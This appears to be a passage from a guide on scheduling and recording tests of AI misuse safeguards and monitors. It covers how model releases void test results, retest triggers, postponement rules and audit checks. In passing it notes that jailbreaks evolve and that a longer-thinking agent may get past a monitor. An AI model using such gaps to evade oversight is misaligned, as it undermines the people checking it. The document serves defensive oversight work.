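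A real schedule might also use different validity periods for different safeguards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that evidence about a model and its classifiers goes out of date fastest, because jailbreaks and models keep changing, while evidence about logging, access controls and monitoring systems goes out of date more slowly. On that view, a pass for account-level monitoring could reasonably stay valid for longer than a pass for refusal training. The schedule here uses four weeks for every safeguard only to keep the arithmetic simple.

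### Why testing only at releases is same-day testing

A developer may test every safeguard thoroughly before each release and run no tests in between. This amounts to testing all the safeguards at the same time, even if nobody planned it. If releases come every 12 weeks and a pass is valid for four weeks, no safeguard has a valid result for the other eight.

Tests at release are still worth doing because many things change at once, but safeguards also change afterwards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*System Card*, 2026) with a safeguard that would limit its help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic undid this within 48 hours, and users now see a switch to an older model instead. A test of the hidden version would have been out of date almost at once, even though the model hadn't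 changed.

At the launch, Anthropic also said that its classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests and that it would refine them. Loosening a classifier to allow more harmless requests can also let more harmful ones through, so such a change needs its own test.

### What a new model does to the calendar

In a later cycle, the next four tests again fall in weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12, counted from the action monitor's last test. In week 7 the company releases a new model, which voids the results for every safeguard except account-level monitoring.

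| Safeguard | Last test | Pass counted until | Position after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Week 3 | Week 7 | Void |
| Classifier | Week 6 | Week 10 | Void |
| Account-level monitoring | 10 weeks earlier | Week 1 | Unaffected, but expired |
| Action monitor | 7 weeks earlier | Week 4 | Void, and already expired |

The classifier's result was the only one that had not expired. If the company retests nothing, no safeguard will have a valid result until it tests account-level monitoring in week 9.

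After that the calendar is misleading because it looks fine again. The company doesn't test the action monitor with the new model until week 12, refusal training until week 15 or the classifier until week 18. The classifier therefore protects the new model for 11 weeks before anyone tests them together.

The length of the gap depends on when the new model arrives. A model that arrives between weeks 9 and 12 causes no gap, because account-level monitoring has just passed its test and that result stays valid. One that arrives just after week 3 or week 6 leaves nearly three weeks with no valid result. If the release is equally likely to fall on any day of the cycle, the average gap is about 1.1 weeks.

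### Three ways to close the gap

| Remedy | Extra tests | Safeguards with a valid result in week 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Retest everything before release | 4 | All four |
| Test account-level monitoring early | None | Account-level monitoring |
| Change one safeguard at a time | 1, plus a short check | Refusal training and, if it passes the check, the classifier |

**Retesting everything.** The company tests all four safeguards with the new model before releasing it. It can then keep its old test dates, because these passes last until week 11 and the next round of testing is in week 9. The company could avoid one test by leaving account-level monitoring until week 9.

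Testing all four safeguards with the new model before release is the only remedy that covers them all from the first day, but the release has to wait for the slowest test. Splitting the tests between different people also helps, so that nobody repeats the same mistake on all four.

**Testing the unchanged safeguard early.** The company moves the test of account-level monitoring from week 9 to week 7. This adds no tests, but the pass then expires in week 11, a week before the action monitor's test. The company has to move that test a week earlier too, or it will only have moved the gap. Alternatively, it can add a test in week 7 and keep the one in week 9.

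Account-level monitoring is also a weak safeguard to rely on alone, because much of it happens after the conversations it reviews.

Account-level monitoring may also have changed, even if nobody has touched its code. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2 triggered about 55 per cent fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version. If the monitoring flags customers who trigger many blocks, a drop like that changes its input. The company should check for such changes before it carries over an old test result.

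**Changing one safeguard at a time.** In week 7 the company replaces only the model. Refusal training is part of the model, so it needs a test before release. The action monitor stays on its current version until its test date in week 12, and the classifier until its test date in week 18. The company tests each replacement when it installs it. Because the classifier doesn't change in week 7, its pass from week 6 can count until week 10, provided a short check shows that it still handles the new model's answers.

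If something breaks, staff know which change to suspect, and one bad update can't disable everything. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of the damage a single accepted change can do. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems.

Some safeguard updates can't wait, however. A linear probe usually needs retraining when the model changes, and an old action monitor may be too weak to follow a much more capable agent.

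A developer can also stage the release. The Frontier Model Forum describes starting with a small group under strict monitoring and widening access as the developer validates its controls. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 for selected cyber defenders only, as FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) reports, and made it generally available on 10 November. FORSMILE notes that the announcement gave no reason for the limit. Those 13 days are almost as long as the two unverified weeks in the example, so with a similar release, only a small group of chosen users would have had access for most of that gap.

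Full retesting before release seems best if the tests take days. If they take weeks, the company could release the model to a small group, test account-level monitoring early, and finish the other tests before releasing it to everyone.

### When releases come faster than the test cycle

A 12-week cycle is slow compared with the pace of model releases in 2026. In the Chinese report *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), 新智元 put Anthropic's average gap between flagship models at 46 days in the first half of the year and 26 days from July to late September. At the faster pace, Anthropic would release about three flagship models in each 12-week cycle.

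Suppose a developer released models on the same dates as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models: 28 May (Opus 4.8), 9 June (Fable 5), 24 July (Opus 5), 1 September (Fable 5.1), 22 September (Opus 5.5) and 9 November (Fable 5.2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives the September date. The longest gap between these releases is 48 days.

Suppose also that each release voids every result except the one for account-level monitoring, and that the developer starts by testing all four safeguards on 28 May. The table covers the 165 days up to the last release, on 9 November, and leaves out the tests for that release.

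| Plan | Tests | Days with no valid result |
|---|---|---|
| All four together every 12 weeks | 8 | 109 |
| All four before each release, none in between | 20 | 48 |
| Staggered, with no retests at releases | 11 | 24 |
| Staggered, with the three void safeguards retested before each release | 23 | 0 |

The staggered schedule leaves 24 unverified days, half as many as testing at every release, and uses slightly more than half as many tests. Those days fall in three gaps, each following a release.

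But counting those days makes the staggered schedule look better than it is. Its classifier tests fall on 9 July and 1 October, so the classifier is never tested while Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 is the newest model. The action monitor is never tested while Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 is the newest. A developer should treat one valid result somewhere in the system as a minimum, not as proof that each safeguard works with each model.

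Retesting before each release fixes both problems but requires 23 tests in under 24 weeks, or about one a week. That pace is realistic for automated attacks but probably not for searches by skilled people, so those searches would have to cover the parts of a safeguard that stay the same from one model to the next.

The example makes scheduling look easier than it is by assuming that each release replaces the previous model, whereas developers usually keep several in service. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic would retire Fable 5.2 no earlier than 9 November 2027. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2, with fewer cyber and biology safeguards, to organisations it has verified. A pass for Fable's classifier is therefore no evidence about Mythos, and the schedule needs a separate line for each.

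Customers do switch models quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports data from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to AI models. Use of a typical model peaked within four weeks of launch and had a half-life of about six weeks, half the length of the cycle. This favours testing early in a model's life, when most people are using it, but doesn't justify dropping the tests later, because an attacker can choose whichever available model has the weakest safeguards.

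### Triggers for an extra test

A trigger should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that lets a developer update its mitigations "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", because the framework gives too little detail on what would make an update necessary. A schedule can name both the event and the test it triggers.

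| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the current one | Refusal training, the classifier and the action monitor |
| New version, threshold or setting for a safeguard | That safeguard, on every route to the model |
| Change to a shared setting or service | Every safeguard that depends on it |
| New tool, memory or permission for the agent | Refusal training and the action monitor |
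| New published way round safeguards | Every safeguard meant to stop that attack |
| Serious incident or failed test | All four |

The agent's memory and tools are on the list because they can change its behaviour even when the model stays the same. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the exact configuration that the developer will deploy, including retained memory, tool policies and workflows. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding to the list an increase in the computing power a model can use while answering. An agent that thinks for longer may get past a monitor that used to stop it.

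Some triggers come from outside the company. The UK AISI includes new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways to get round safeguards among the developments that can change what people can do with a model. Somebody at the developer has to watch for these, because they won't appear in internal logs.

For internal changes, using software is safer than relying on memory. The system that deploys a new classifier can void the old pass and open a test request. It could also send that request automatically to any outside evaluators.

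### Follow-up tests after a failure

Suppose the classifier fails its test in week 6. Refusal training's pass is valid until week 7, and the next scheduled test is in week 9. The failure therefore leaves a two-week gap in a schedule that seemed to have a week to spare.

The 24-hour limit for checking a second generator at American nuclear plants seems reasonable here too. On the same day, staff can send each of the other safeguards something it should stop, and repeat the attack that got past the classifier to see whether anything else catches it. They should begin with the safeguards that share something with the classifier or are also language models.

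These quick checks shouldn't restart the four-week period, because they cover only one attack or one type of fault. To close the gap, the company needs either the repaired classifier or another safeguard to pass a full test by week 7.

If it can't get one, it has to reduce the risk another way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer who keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, drawing on black markets, social media and new jailbreaks. Before its risk estimate passes a limit set in advance, the developer strengthens the faulty safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the AI system. In the hacking example, the company could take away the agent's network tools until a full test passes. It is better to agree on this before any test fails, when nobody is under pressure to keep the product running.

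### Who may postpone a test

The people who run a safeguard should be able to request a delay to its test but not approve one. They have the most to lose from a bad result, and they are usually busiest right after something has changed.

Two papers on oversight suggest who could make decisions about postponed safeguard tests, though neither discusses such tests. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit, in which a chief audit executive proposes a plan for about a year ahead and the board approves it. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee responsible for safety to be formally accountable for acting on evaluators' findings, and want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body.

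Under the illustrative schedule, the senior safety employee could postpone a test as long as another safeguard's pass remains valid until the new date. The classifier's test could then move from week 6 to week 7, when refusal training's pass runs out. A longer delay would need the oversight body's approval and temporary limits on the agent. Nobody whose main job is to meet the release date should approve either kind of delay.

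When a test is delayed, the later dates should stay where they are. If the classifier's test slips to week 7, the next one is still due in week 18. If the later dates moved too, a series of small delays would bring the tests back together over a year or two.

Postponing a test is sometimes safer, for instance when it would switch off one safeguard and staff can't verify any of the others. The company should still record the missed date and treat that safeguard as unverified.

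### What to record

This is what the record of the classifier's test in week 6 might look like.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Output classifier, version 14, blocking threshold 0.8 |
| Model and configuration | Model released in week 0, with memory and command-line access |
| Routes tested | Public app and developer interface, but not the contractor platform |
| Method | 40 hours by two outside testers, using attacks not used to train the classifier |
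| Result | Pass |
| Counts until | Week 10 |
| Void if | The model, classifier, threshold or traffic routing changes, or an attack succeeds |
| Latest passes elsewhere | Refusal training in week 3, the other two in week 0 |

The line on routes records something the test did not cover. The line on method matters because a classifier may do well against attacks its developers used to tune it. For a similar reason, the survey on self-improvement says developers should evaluate a new version independently of the scores they used to select it.

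Staff should fill in the "void if" line at the time of the test, while the testers remember what they assumed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a fuller format for this. A defeater is anything that could undermine a safety argument, and each card records what would trigger it, how often it might occur and when in the system's life it matters. The cards also cover possible future events, so that somebody returns to them as conditions change.

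For each delay, the record should include the original date, the new date, the reason and the approver's name. For each failure, it should include the date the fault began, if that can be established, and the results of the follow-up tests. AISI has published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* with a template, which a developer could use instead of designing its own form.

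### Checks for a reviewer

An internal auditor or an outsider can judge a schedule without running any attacks. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Every pass that is valid when the review starts would expire before the review ends, so the reviewer should focus on whether the process works.

The reviewer first needs a list of everything in the system. The team behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* spent about a day a week each for three months on one safety case. They could not tell whether it covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. With that list in hand, the reviewer can make these checks:

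- Mark every pass on a calendar, from the actual test date to the expiry date, and look for days with none. The planned dates may have no gaps even when the actual ones do.
- Pick ten changes from the deployment log and look for the retest that should have followed each one. Starting from the company's list of triggers would miss every change that nobody reported.
- Compare the versions in the test records with the versions that were running on those days.
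- Move each future test back by a week, then by two. In the illustrative schedule, one test can slip by a week without leaving a gap, but a two-week slip leaves one.
- Take each shared cause in the inventory and find a scheduled test that would reveal it.
- Follow one failed test from the first report to the final retest, including the checks on the other safeguards.
- Ask why a pass counts for four weeks, and what finding would shorten that period.

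The last check, recommended by DeepMind's reviewers, is to ask how long a safety case remains valid and why. This may be the hardest question for a developer to answer. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the danger level too. The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that could break this assumption, and want the safety case to state what behaviour would make it invalid.

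### Signs that a schedule is failing

The clearest sign that a schedule isn't working is that customers, attackers or staff doing other work keep finding faults before the tests do. One such discovery may be bad luck, but several in a row suggest that the tests cover the wrong things or the wrong routes.

Other signs appear in the dates. Tests drift towards releases because managers ask for results then. Testers finish their reports after the company has replaced the version they tested. Someone extends the validity period from four weeks to six, without new evidence, just as a test is about to run late.

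A long run of passes is suspect if the attacks used in the test have stayed the same. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking how well detection systems perform in use and how sophisticated attacks are becoming. If attacks are improving and the safeguards still pass the same test every time, the test has probably become too easy.

Too much testing can also wear staff out, a problem Gomez and colleagues call "assurance fatigue". Staff start copying old answers into new forms, or skip the scheduled tests because the extra ones before releases take all their time. If either happens for two cycles in a row, the company is no longer really testing every 12 weeks, and it needs more testers, faster tests or fewer releases.
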